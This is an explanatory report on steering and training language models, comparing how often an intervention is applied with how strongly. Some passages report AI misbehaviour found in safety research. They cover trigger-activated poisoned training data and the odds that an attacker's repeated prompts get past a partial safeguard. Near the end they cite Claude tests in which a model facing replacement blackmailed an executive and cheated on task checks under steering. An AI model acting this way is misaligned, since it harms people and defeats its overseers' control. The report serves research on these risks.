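# Frequency and Magnitude as Separate Ways of Controlling AI Model Behaviour

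## What it means to apply an intervention more often or more strongly

An intervention on an AI model is a deliberate change to its internal activity, training data or training objective, made to change how it behaves. Developers intervene, for example, to make a language model less toxic or less likely to flatter its users. Most interventions have two settings, frequency and magnitude. Frequency is the share of places where the intervention acts, such as the share of words in an answer or of examples in a training set. Magnitude is how strongly it acts in each place. A developer who wants a larger effect can raise either one, and it is not obvious which gives better control.

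### Steering and training a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. It produces one token at a time, and each prediction depends on everything before it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A change at one token can therefore affect later tokens, because each generated token becomes part of the input for those that follow.

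Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the context so far as a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The residual stream is the running total passed from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, which is the list of numbers that stands for the token at the input. It can have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Because every layer adds to this total, a developer can add to it too, and the addition persists unless a later layer removes it. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, can also carry the addition to other tokens' streams.

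A steering vector is an addition of this sort. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates the usual method with code safety. A developer runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts the malicious average from the safe one to get a direction, v. When the model answers a new prompt, the developer adds αv to the residual stream at that layer. The steering coefficient α sets how far the activations move along v, and a negative α moves them the opposite way. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, according to the definition in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026).

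Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the example answers more likely. The learning rate sets the size of that adjustment. Lambert reports that the open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in its original training and 0.00001 in fine-tuning, which is thirty times smaller.

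Reinforcement learning replaces the example answers with a score. The model writes an answer, a reward model (a second model, often trained on human preferences between answers) scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the model can drift into text that scores well but is useless. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty, and developers find a suitable value by trial. *RLBFF* (2025) tested five values between 0.001 and 0.3 for one training job and found that 0.01 worked best.

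### The gate and the coefficient

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, write steering in a form that keeps the two settings apart. At token t, the residual stream receives

m_t · α · v

Here v is a steering vector of length 1, α is the magnitude, and m_t is the gate, which is 1 if token t receives the push and 0 if it doesn't. The frequency, p, is the average of m_t over all tokens. Standard practice is dense steering, which sets the gate to 1 everywhere, so p = 1 and only α can be adjusted. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, adds αv at every token position. Eshraghi and colleagues instead flip a weighted coin at each token to set the gate. With p = 0.5 and α = 8, about half the tokens receive a push of 8 and the rest receive nothing; with p = 1 and α = 4, every token receives a push of 4. The average push is the same in both cases, but the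 formula doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way.

Doubling the length of v and halving α leaves the push unchanged, so a coefficient means little without the vector it multiplies. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of building the vector and found that, on two of their three models, one method needed coefficients roughly 20 times larger than the other for comparable effects. Differences in vector length may explain some of that gap.

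The frequency p also measures only the share of tokens for which a gate opens, so two gates with the same p can select different tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) calls this choice of tokens allocation and treats it as a control axis separate from magnitude. At the paper's smallest budgets, gates that chose tokens by how far the text had strayed from the target had two to three times the effect of a random gate.

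The same form also applies to training, though less neatly. The unit is a training example rather than a token, and the gate is 1 when the example comes from the source of interest. The average of the gate is the mixture fraction, the share of the training set that comes from that source. If the source consists of poisoned examples (those associated with an unwanted trait), the mixture fraction is the poisoned-data fraction, and the remaining examples are clean. The magnitude is each example's weight in the training objective multiplied by the learning rate.

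The comparison between steering and training is imperfect. When the gate is 0, an unsteered token receives nothing, but a place in the training set without a poisoned example usually holds a clean one, which pushes the weights in its own direction. Training also has no single fixed v, since each example pulls the weights differently and that pull changes as the model learns. The magnitude settings also differ in what they affect. A loss weight can apply to one group of examples, while the learning rate scales the effect of poisoned and clean examples alike. A larger β strengthens the KL penalty, which usually makes the change in the model smaller.

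| Setting | Type | What a higher value does |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens with the gate open | Frequency | Steers more of the tokens in a response |
| Mixture fraction | Frequency | Draws more of the training set from one source |
| Poisoned-data fraction | Frequency | Puts poisoned examples in the place of clean ones |
| Steering coefficient (α) | Magnitude | Moves the activations further along v |
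| Loss weight | Magnitude | Makes each chosen example count for more |
| KL penalty (β) | Magnitude | Charges more for departing from the reference model |
| Learning rate | Magnitude | Moves the weights further at every step |

### The frequency of the behaviour is something else

A developer sets p but has to measure the behaviour rate, which is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, and the two numbers need not match. In one printed sample from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues had a model continue the words "Keep in mind this" while they steered it towards fear. A classifier put the probability of fear at 0.018 without steering, and at 0.98 under both dense steering and steering with p = 0.5. Halving the frequency did not halve the effect in this sample, though a single sample picked for display is weak evidence about the average.

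The behaviour rate may also be above zero before any intervention. Fan and colleagues excluded cases in which the unsteered model already showed the target trait, such as a formal academic tone in a summary of an academic paper. Otherwise, they would have credited steering with things the model did anyway.

The behaviour rate also depends on the test prompts. Suppose that 1% of a training set teaches a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The trained model might then have a behaviour rate close to 100% on test prompts that contain the phrase and zero on those that don't, even though the share of training data is the same 1% in both cases.

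### What to count

Frequency is the share of units, such as tokens, responses, training examples or batches, that receive the intervention. The choice of unit can change the number enormously. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) adds its vector only at the last token of the prompt. Every response gets the intervention, so p is 1 when counted by response. If the prompt and answer are 100 tokens each, p is only 0.5% when counted by token, because the vector is added at one of the 200 tokens.

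Eshraghi and colleagues ran into the same issue when they compared flipping a coin for each token with flipping one coin per sequence. The single flip decides whether to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens. At p = 0.5 it steers half of the sequences, but only an eighth of the tokens if each sequence is 128 tokens long and only the first 32 can be steered. Flipping for each token had the larger effect at the same nominal p, with roughly twice the gain in one test of steering towards fear. Part of that advantage could come from steering more tokens. The researchers report that when the two methods steer equal numbers of tokens, which one does better depends on the task.

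Batching spreads an intervention even more widely across training. OLMo 2's developers fine-tuned it with 256 prompts per batch, according to Lambert. If 1% of a well-shuffled training set were poisoned, a batch of that size would contain between two and three poisoned examples on average, and the poison would affect about 92% of training steps.

Length complicates the mixture fraction further. For one stage of training, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used a mix of roughly three quarters reasoning problems and one quarter general queries. Those are shares of examples. If the reasoning answers were five times as long as the others, they would make up 94% of the tokens. Which of the two shares governs training depends on how the software averages the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Lambert works through the case of one answer of 4 tokens and another of 7,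 in the setting of reinforcement learning. If the software averages within each answer first, both answers have equal influence, and each token of the short one counts for almost twice as much as a token of the long one. If it averages over all the tokens at once, every token counts the same and the short answer's share of the influence drops from a half to 36%. An engineer could make that change without touching the data, and the recorded mixture fraction would not move. (Whether a share is the right quantity at all, as opposed to an absolute count of examples, is a separate question.)

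### Smooth, predictable and auditable

Any claim that one setting gives better control than another needs a standard that an experiment could fail.

Control is smooth if small changes to a setting produce small changes in behaviour, always in the same direction and without thresholds. A dose-response curve tests this by plotting the behaviour rate against one setting, with all the others held fixed. Control is not smooth if a higher setting gives less of the behaviour, or if one small step accounts for most of the total change. Both problems occur with the steering coefficient, α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows. Fan and colleagues found that for some traits, the output goes from barely showing the trait to being incoherent within a narrow range of α, while other traits shift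 gradually.

Whether a change in behaviour looks gradual can depend on what is plotted. In the simplified model, the probability of the target concept as a whole rises in an S-shaped curve, even though the probabilities of most of its individual tokens rise and then fall. If each prompt has a sharp threshold at a different α, the average over many prompts will still look smooth, but that average is little help in choosing α for a single prompt. What counts as a small step also differs between the controls. The frequency p runs from 0 to 1 and can sensibly be changed by a percentage point, but α has no natural upper limit, and researchers often search β in tenfold jumps. A fair comparison has to express steps in a common measure, for instance as a fraction of the range over which the behaviour changes and the text stays coherent.

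Control is predictable if one can compute the effect at an untried setting from the settings already tried, and if repeated runs agree. To test the first condition, a researcher fits a curve to some of the settings, predicts the behaviour rate at others, and then measures it. The claim should state which settings and models the prediction is meant to cover. A curve that works between two tried values of α may fail on another model. With one of the two methods that Fan and colleagues tested, the range of α needed on a Llama model was over 20 times smaller than on the other two models.

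To test the second half, the researcher repeats the run with fresh randomness. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the model always picks its most probable next token, which removes chance from the choice of words. A coin-flip gate reintroduces chance by randomly selecting which tokens to steer. Over a response of 128 tokens at p = 0.5, the realised ratio (the share of tokens actually steered) will be between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of runs, and two runs with the same ratio will still steer different tokens. The ratio varies less when responses are longer or when it is averaged over more of them.

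Control is auditable if a third party can establish which setting the developer used and what it did. A test has to fix the auditor's access in advance, because an auditor with the training data and the logs can check more than one with only the model's answers. The auditor then tries to recover the setting to within a stated margin. The number alone is seldom enough. An auditor can learn very little from an α of 4 without knowing the vector, its length and the layer, and a p of 0.5 needs its unit and preferably a record of which gates opened. The setting that took effect may also differ from the intended one. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues tuned every gate to the same target frequency on one set of prompts, then measured the realised ratio on the test prompts because the tuning did not guarantee a match. The realised ratio stayed close to the target.

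Measuring the effect of a setting requires a comparison with the same system when the intervention is off. *From Behavior to Mechanism* includes a run of its steering code with α = 0 for this purpose. The original answers had come from different serving software, so the run at zero measured how much the two setups differed without steering. Without such a run, an auditor could easily mistake a software difference for an effect of the steering vector.

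## What each setting should do in theory

In theory, the behaviour rate rises in a straight line as a developer applies an intervention to a larger share of responses, and along an S-curve as the developer applies it more strongly. The straight line depends on each response getting the intervention throughout or not at all. Switching the intervention on for individual tokens can produce curves of many shapes. The worked numbers for all three cases are this report's own illustrations, not measurements.

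### Gating whole responses

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in a share B0 of its responses without steering, and in a share B1 when the developer steers every token at full strength. Before each response, the developer flips a weighted coin. With probability p, the steering stays on for the whole response, and otherwise it stays off. The expected behaviour rate is then

B(p) = (1 − p)·B0 + p·B1

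This is a straight line from B0 to B1. Every response comes from one of two fixed systems, so p changes only their proportions. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) uses the same construction for agents that act in steps. Under its "mixed policy", the agent picks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) at random before an episode and follows it to the end. Each expected outcome of the mixture is the weighted average of its members' expected outcomes. The same holds for side effects, so the average loss of quality also rises in a straight line with p.

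If B0 = 5% and B1 = 90%, each extra tenth of p adds 8.5 percentage points to the behaviour rate. A developer who wants a rate of 20% can compute p = 15/85, or about 18%, after measuring only B0 and B1. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on why the steering works.

The line holds only if the coin flip is independent of the prompt. If the gate opened first on the prompts where steering works best, the rate would rise quickly and then level off. The responses must also be separate. In a conversation, a steered first answer becomes part of the input for the second, so an unsteered second answer may no longer show the behaviour at rate B0. The line also gives only an expected rate. At p = 0.5, a test of 100 responses would show a rate between about 38% and 57% in 95% of runs.

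Eshraghi and colleagues' block gate, which makes one coin flip per sequence, allows a rough check of the theory. Tripling p from 0.3 to 0.9 should triple the effect. On Gemma-2 2B with a 64-token window, this change multiplied the reduction in toxicity by 3.4 and the gain in fear by 2.6. Given the reported spreads, both results are consistent with a factor of three.

### Turning up the strength

In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, adding a push αv, where α sets the strength, multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(αM) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each token has its own score M, which is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept.

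Suppose there are only two outcomes: the model shows the behaviour or it doesn't. The multiplication then changes the odds, B/(1 − B), by the same factor for every unit of α. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line:

log-odds of B(α) = log-odds of B0 + kα

Here k is the difference between the two outcomes' scores. Converting the log-odds back into a rate gives an S-curve. A whole concept can involve many tokens with different scores, so its log-odds may not follow an exact straight line, and its S-curve is then distorted along the α axis.

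Information geometry, which studies probability distributions as points in a space, calls these two ways of moving between distributions the m-mixture and the e-mixture. *AMiD* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies them to training a small language model to imitate a large one. An m-mixture takes the weighted arithmetic average of two distributions and follows a straight line in probability, while an e-mixture takes the weighted geometric average and follows a straight line in log-probability. Gating whole responses gives an m-mixture of the steered and unsteered response distributions. Under the multiplication rule above, half-strength steering gives an e-mixture of the steered and unsteered next-token distributions (this report's own derivation).

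The table compares the two curves for B0 = 5% and B1 = 90%. For gating, the setting is p, with steering at full strength. For strength, the setting is the share of the full coefficient, with every token steered.

| Share of the full setting | Rate under whole-response gating | Rate under weaker steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| One quarter | 26% | 16% |
| One half | 47.5% | 41% |
| Three quarters | 69% | 71% |
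| 1 | 90% | 90% |

The slope of the S-curve is k·B(1 − B), which is greatest when the rate is 50%. In this example, the rate climbs by 2.4 points per tenth of the full strength at the start, 12.9 at the steepest point and 4.6 at the end, against a constant 8.5 for gating. This difference is modest, but it grows when the end points are more extreme. If full steering takes the rate from 0.1% to 99.9%, the middle tenth of the strength range raises it by 33 points, while increasing p by 0.1 raises it by 10.

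Real models follow the S-curve fairly well within limits. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards five personas, such as a psychopathic one, and measured its answers to yes-or-no questions. A formula in which log-odds are linear in steering strength predicted the average answers at strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. The formula held only over a limited range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some other models.

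The formula has a second term, which grows with the number of examples of the persona in the prompt. The effects of the examples and the vector add in log-odds, so the steep part of the S-curve comes at a lower coefficient when the prompt already makes the behaviour more likely. The same coefficient can therefore be on the flat part of the curve for one prompt and on the steep part for another.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived a similar curve in a different way in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They assumed that a flat boundary in the model's last layer separates good answers from bad ones, and that steering pushes across it. From this they proved that the behaviour score is at least a hyperbolic tangent of the coefficient, which is equivalent to a minimum shift in log-odds per unit of strength. Llama 2 13B followed the predicted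 shape, but the steepness that best fitted its behaviour was between 0.5 and 3, while their direct estimates from the activations were between 0.1 and 0.4. A developer could have used the theory to predict the curve's shape, but would have had to measure its steepness.

### Flipping a coin for each token

The effect of frequency is generally no longer linear when the gate acts on tokens, because steering one token can change all the later ones. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) stresses that the model cannot revise a token once it has been generated. A response with half its tokens steered can therefore be a text that neither the steered nor the unsteered system would have produced.

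Two tokens are enough to show the problem. Let b0, b1 and b2 be the behaviour rates when the developer steers none, one or both of them, and suppose it makes no difference which one. Then

B(p) = (1 − p)²·b0 + 2p(1 − p)·b1 + p²·b2

This curve is a straight line only if b1 lies halfway between b0 and b2. If one steered token is enough to produce the behaviour, the curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. If the behaviour needs both tokens to be steered, the curve rises slowly at first and then steepens.

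Reinforcement learning theory has the same distinction. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) notes that a policy picked at random once, at the start, need not match any policy that randomises separately at each step. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) treats the case where a new policy replaces the old one with probability p at every step. The guaranteed gain is one term proportional to p minus another proportional to p², so it is nearly linear for small p. The coefficient on p² contains the cube of the effective episode length, while the coefficient on p contains only the first power, so the near-linear range can shrink quickly as episodes get longer. The guarantee is a lower bound, though, and the true curve may bend less.

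A toy model gives a sense of the possible size of the effect. Suppose each steered token sets off the behaviour with probability q, independently of the others, and unsteered tokens never do. A response of n tokens shows the behaviour if at least one token sets it off:

B(p) = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

With q = 0.05 and n = 100, the share of responses showing the behaviour is 39% at p = 0.1, 92% at p = 0.5 and 99% at p = 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 39 points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than half a point. Response length matters just as much. At p = 0.1, a 20-token response shows the behaviour 10% of the time and a 500-token response 92% of the time, so a p chosen on short answers would be badly wrong for long ones.

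The toy model treats all tokens as equal and independent, but real tokens are neither. The matching formula for mistakes is (1 − r) raised to the length of the output, which *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) calls naive. The paper argues that errors are correlated because attention repeatedly passes tokens through the same matrices. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that these few largely determine whether a long output is correct. Its argument combines other researchers' findings and does not fit the formula to data.

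Changing the toy model along these lines changes the curve (these variants are derived here):

- If only 9 of the 100 tokens matter, each with q = 0.4, the rate is 31% at p = 0.1, 87% at p = 0.5 and 99% at p = 1.
- If a single token decides the outcome, the rate is pq and the straight line returns.
- If the pushes accumulate and the behaviour appears only after 50 steered tokens out of 100, the rate is 3% at p = 0.4, 54% at p = 0.5 and 98% at p = 0.6.

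The last of these has a sharper threshold than the S-curve for strength in the table. Eshraghi and colleagues' measurements for toxicity look more like the early-rising curves, but the theory doesn't imply that other behaviours will do the same.

### Spreading the same average dose

A developer can apply the same average steering strength by steering a share p of responses at strength α (gating) or all of them at strength pα (steady weak steering). Let f(α) be the increase in the behaviour rate at strength α, so that f(0) = 0. Gating then raises the overall rate by p·f(α), while steady weak steering raises it by f(pα).

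The curvature of f between 0 and α determines which is larger. Gating at full strength has more effect if f is convex (it gets steeper), and weak steering has more if f is concave (it gets flatter). This follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, though the application to steering is this report's own derivation. For individual tokens, the toy model gives the same comparison, between p·q(α) and q(pα), where q now depends on the strength.

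An S-curve is convex below a rate of 50% and concave above it. In the worked example, a quarter of the full dose adds 21 points through gating and 11 through weak steering. The two methods add the same amount at about two thirds of the full dose, and weak steering adds slightly more beyond that. If full strength never took the rate above 50%, gating would add more at every p.

The advantage reverses when the aim is to suppress a behaviour that is already rare. Suppose full steering cuts an unwanted behaviour from 5% to 0.1%. Steering half of the responses at full strength leaves a rate of 2.6%. Steering all of them at half strength leaves 0.7%, because most of the reduction comes from the first half of the steering strength.

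Gating also reduces quality more than steady weak steering does if the loss is proportional to the square of the strength, as Wolf and colleagues and Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive for small pushes. Up to a common constant, the loss is p²α² for steady weak steering and pα² for gating, so gating loses twice as much quality at p = 0.5 and four times as much at p = 0.25.

Equal doses don't have equal effects, however, so it is fairer to compare the two methods at the same behaviour rate. To reach 26% in the worked example, gating needs p = 0.25 and causes 25% of the quality loss of full steering. Steady steering needs 37% of the full strength and causes 14% of that loss. But if full steering raises the rate from 0.1% to 99.9% and the developer wants only 1%, gating causes 0.9% of the full loss and steady steering 2.8%. In that case, most of the weak push falls on the flat part of the curve,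 where it reduces quality but has almost no effect on the behaviour rate. Both results assume that the quadratic rule holds up to full strength, which is doubtful for large pushes.

### The case for frequency as the smoother control

The argument that frequency gives smoother control than strength has five steps:

1. The gate makes one random decision per response and ignores the prompt. The developer can ensure this by design.
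2. The expected behaviour rate is then a weighted average of B0 and B1. This is the mixed-policy result from Miryoosefi and colleagues, and the application to steered responses is derived here.
3. Equal steps in p therefore produce equal steps in the expected rate, and measurements at the two ends fix the whole line. This follows from step 2 by arithmetic.
4. Strength moves the log-odds in an approximately straight line, so the rate follows an S-curve whose position and steepness vary. Taimeskhanov, Bigelow, Wolf and their colleagues support this under the conditions described above.
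5. Frequency is therefore the smoother and more predictable control of the average rate. This conclusion is derived here.

Step 1 excludes token gating, the form of frequency control that Eshraghi and colleagues mainly recommend. Step 5 also needs a qualification, because a developer who has measured an S-curve can relabel the strength control so that equal steps on the new scale produce equal steps in behaviour. Whole-response gating saves the developer from measuring the middle of the curve, and from measuring it again when the model or the prompts change, but it still requires a fresh measurement of the two ends.

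A more serious objection is that two settings with the same average can have very different effects on individual responses. If the intervention is a safeguard, p = 0.5 leaves half of the responses unprotected. Miryoosefi and colleagues' safety constraints have the same problem because they apply to the average of the mixture. Their test environment limited how often an agent hit a rock. An equal mix of a policy that never hits the rock and one that hits it in 20% of episodes would meet a 10% limit, even though the second policy exceeds that limit whenever it is selected.

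On any prompt, gating cannot bring the rate of harm below (1 − p) times the unsteered rate. Even a perfect safeguard would need p = 0.9 to cut harm to a tenth. Weaker steering has no such floor. This difference arises because, as Shin and colleagues describe, an m-mixture can produce anything that either of its two distributions can, while an e-mixture can produce only what both can.

This matters most on prompts written to defeat the safeguard. Suppose the model complies with such a prompt 90% of the time without steering and 0.1% of the time with full steering. Gating half of the responses leaves a compliance rate of 45%, and an attacker who tries five times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Half-strength steering leaves a rate of 9%, and the same attacker's chance is a little over a third. Half strength isn't always safer, though. If full steering cuts compliance from 99.9%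 to 10%, gating half of the responses leaves a rate of 55% and half strength leaves 91%.

Token gating weakens the objection, because a 100-token response at p = 0.5 will almost always be steered at some tokens. But if the outcome depends on three particular tokens, one response in eight will not be steered at any of them.

For some behaviours, the average is what the developer wants to control. A developer might want a model to end 30% of its answers with a question, and no user is worse off for getting an answer without one. For a safeguard, a developer could keep a weak push on every response, so that none goes unprotected, and use the gate only to add more (a design derived here). The behaviour rate would still follow a straight line in p, from 0.7% at p = 0 to 0.1% at p = 1 in the earlier suppression example.

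## Steering strength

Under dense steering, the S-curve from the theory describes how α affects many behaviours, but only over part of α's range. Beyond that part, the generated text breaks down. The limit depends on the vector, layer, model and prompt.

### What the simplified model assumes and predicts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume a vocabulary divided into separate concepts of equal size. In their small example, the nine tokens are three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from one concept only. That concept is the only thing about the context that affects the next token, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model stores one list of numbers for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to score the possible next tokens. It has no attention or stack of layers. The proofs also assume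 perfect training, so the unsteered model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly.

The setting is unrealistic, as its authors accept, because real contexts mix concepts and an abstract concept such as honesty has no fixed set of words. But it allows the effect of steering to be derived from one score per token, M, which is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept minus its average after contexts that don't. Steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and then rescales the results. As α increases, a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Raising α shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises that average, so one token after another falls below it and starts to lose probability.

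In an invented example with three possible outcomes, "happy" starts at 5% with M = 1, "ecstatic" starts at 1% with M = 2, and all other words share the remaining 94% with M = 0.

| α | "Happy" | "Ecstatic" | Either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% | 49% |
| 3 | 17% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 | 8% | 89% | 97% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% | 99.6% |

The probability of "happy" peaks near α = 2.3 and then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely, while the probability of a joyful word keeps rising along an S-curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove more generally that every token's probability has a single peak unless its M is the highest or lowest in the vocabulary, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. Over some range of α, therefore, the target words are still becoming more likely, the others are becoming less likely,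 and the model has not yet collapsed onto one or two words. This range varies from prompt to prompt, even in the simplified model, because the peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts.

Steering makes a model worse at predicting real text, which raises its cross-entropy (the average of minus the log-probability that the model gave to each actual next token). For small α, the cross-entropy rises by ½α² times the variance of M among the likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. The rise has no term proportional to α because the cross-entropy is at its minimum when the model is unsteered. A small first step therefore barely raises the cross-entropy, and doubling the step quadruples the rise. Both the rise and the effect of steering come from differences in M between plausible tokens, so a vector that gave them all the same M would change neither the cross-entropy nor the model's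 behaviour.

The quadratic rise can't continue indefinitely in a real transformer, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before turning it into next-token probabilities. Once αv is far longer than everything else in the stream, only the direction of v remains after rescaling. The model then produces the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this limit for a standard transformer, so it doesn't depend on the artificial vocabulary.

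### Tests on eleven models

The same researchers checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and coding. To estimate how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, label each completion. With 384 completions per strength, sampling error alone could move a rate near 50% by about five points either way, and probably more, because the completions share only 12 prompts. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

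The cross-entropy predictions were the most reliable. In all the models, cross-entropy rose in a U-shape around α = 0 and flattened at large strengths. The rise and fall of individual tokens also appeared across models, although the tokens were less related to the concept when early layers were steered. The S-curve was the least reliable prediction, though it held more often than not. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and early layers gave the worst curves.

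Some departures were real failures of steering. Over certain ranges of α, a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the output degenerated. Another departure came from the measurement. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured rate rose, dipped and rose again, so more steering appeared to make the model less evil over part of the range. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had counted as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of this false rise.

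The original judge also counted any word linked to the concept as a success, even in a sentence that made no sense. A string of menacing words would pass, so the S-curve can stay high at strengths where the answers are unusable.

### Dose-response curves that turn down

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient increased, to nearly zero at the largest values. For a minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, trait scores kept rising with stronger steering.

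The two results can be reconciled because the S-curve shows only whether words related to the concept appear, whereas a personality or opinion needs coherent sentences to be recognisable. The inverted U is more relevant for someone who wants usable answers.

The most effective steering coefficient also depends on how the developer built the vector. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. More data therefore raised the usable range of coefficients for the same model and behaviour.

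Some behaviours may also have no usable range of steering strengths. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models as they wrote summaries, using strengths from −5 to 5. On Llama 1B, the sentiment score rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, so the second step had about twice the effect of the first. Quality fell substantially in all the models beyond 2, so most of the useful effect on sentiment came just below that limit. Toxicity barely changed until a strength of about 2, but on Llama 8B the text had already deteriorated markedly above 1, so no strength produced toxicity in summaries that were still worth reading. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training.

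A prompt can move both edges. On Gemma 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with an encouraging prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one. On Llama 3B, moderate strengths raised toxicity strongly only when the model was also prompted to be toxic. These results fit Bigelow and colleagues' finding that the effects of examples in the prompt and a steering vector add in log-odds.

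Before the steered models began to repeat words, they invented facts that suited the requested property, more so for sentiment than for readability. A coherence score could miss this early stage of the breakdown, because a cheerful summary with a made-up happy ending can still be fluent. A developer who sets the upper limit on steering strength by fluency alone would therefore set it too high.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a response as misaligned only if it is both harmful and coherent. On Qwen3.5-27B, with layers 0 to 15 steered together, all 313 responses at strength α = 1 were coherent and only one was misaligned. The count was low again at high strengths because the output had degenerated. A behaviour rate near zero can therefore mean that α is too low or far too high, and a separate quality score is needed to tell which. The sweep covers five strengths,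 too few to locate an optimum or establish a sudden threshold.

### Steering Claude

Frontier laboratories have also steered their own models. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back through the model, and derived a vector for each emotion from the activations. The company then steered the model in behavioural tests, including a fictional scenario in which the model learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. CMOtech reports that an earlier, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering. The "desperate" vector raised this rate and the "calm" vector lowered it.

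The sizes of those changes come from a weaker source. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic Discovers Claude's Internal 'Emotion Vectors' That Steer Behavior* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, the rate rose to 72% with "desperate" and fell to zero with "calm". If the figures are right, steering has a large effect on a serious behaviour in a frontier model. But a baseline and one rate for each vector aren't enough to tell whether the dose-response curve is S-shaped or straight, or how close the steering strength that produced the 72% rate is to the point where the text breaks down.

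In Anthropic's tests of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a task's checks, stronger "desperate" steering increased the cheating. The model's written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical, as The Decoder describes, so measuring the effect of α by the tone of the text would have missed the change in behaviour.

### Whether α carries over to another layer or model

Coefficients are hard to compare partly because vectors differ in length, and researchers can remove that difference by scaling every vector to length 1. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) did this in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, where they steered two models to be less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user's stated opinion). They still needed different search ranges for the coefficients, up to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B and up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are shorter at the steered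 layer. For their main vectors, they chose strengths of 2,000 and 200, respectively.

Even the sign of α wasn't always the same for both models. Steering towards the "Scientist" and "Contrarian" role vectors reduced sycophancy on Gemma, while steering away from them reduced it on Qwen.

The same strength also disturbed Qwen more than Gemma. Kelkar and colleagues tried random vectors at the chosen coefficients and measured the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the honest one. Random vectors lowered this difference by an average of 0.15 on Gemma and 0.76 on Qwen, with wide variation. Some of the apparent effect of a sycophancy vector on Qwen may therefore come from pushing the model hard in any direction.

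One remedy is to measure the push relative to the size of the activations it is added to. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) does this when steering continuations of passages from *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's novel about a steamer in a storm, to be calmer or stormier. It defines strength as the length of the push divided by the average length of the activations at that layer, and tests eight strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Even on this common scale, steering worked best in the middle layers, and it was easier to turn calm passages stormy than the reverse.

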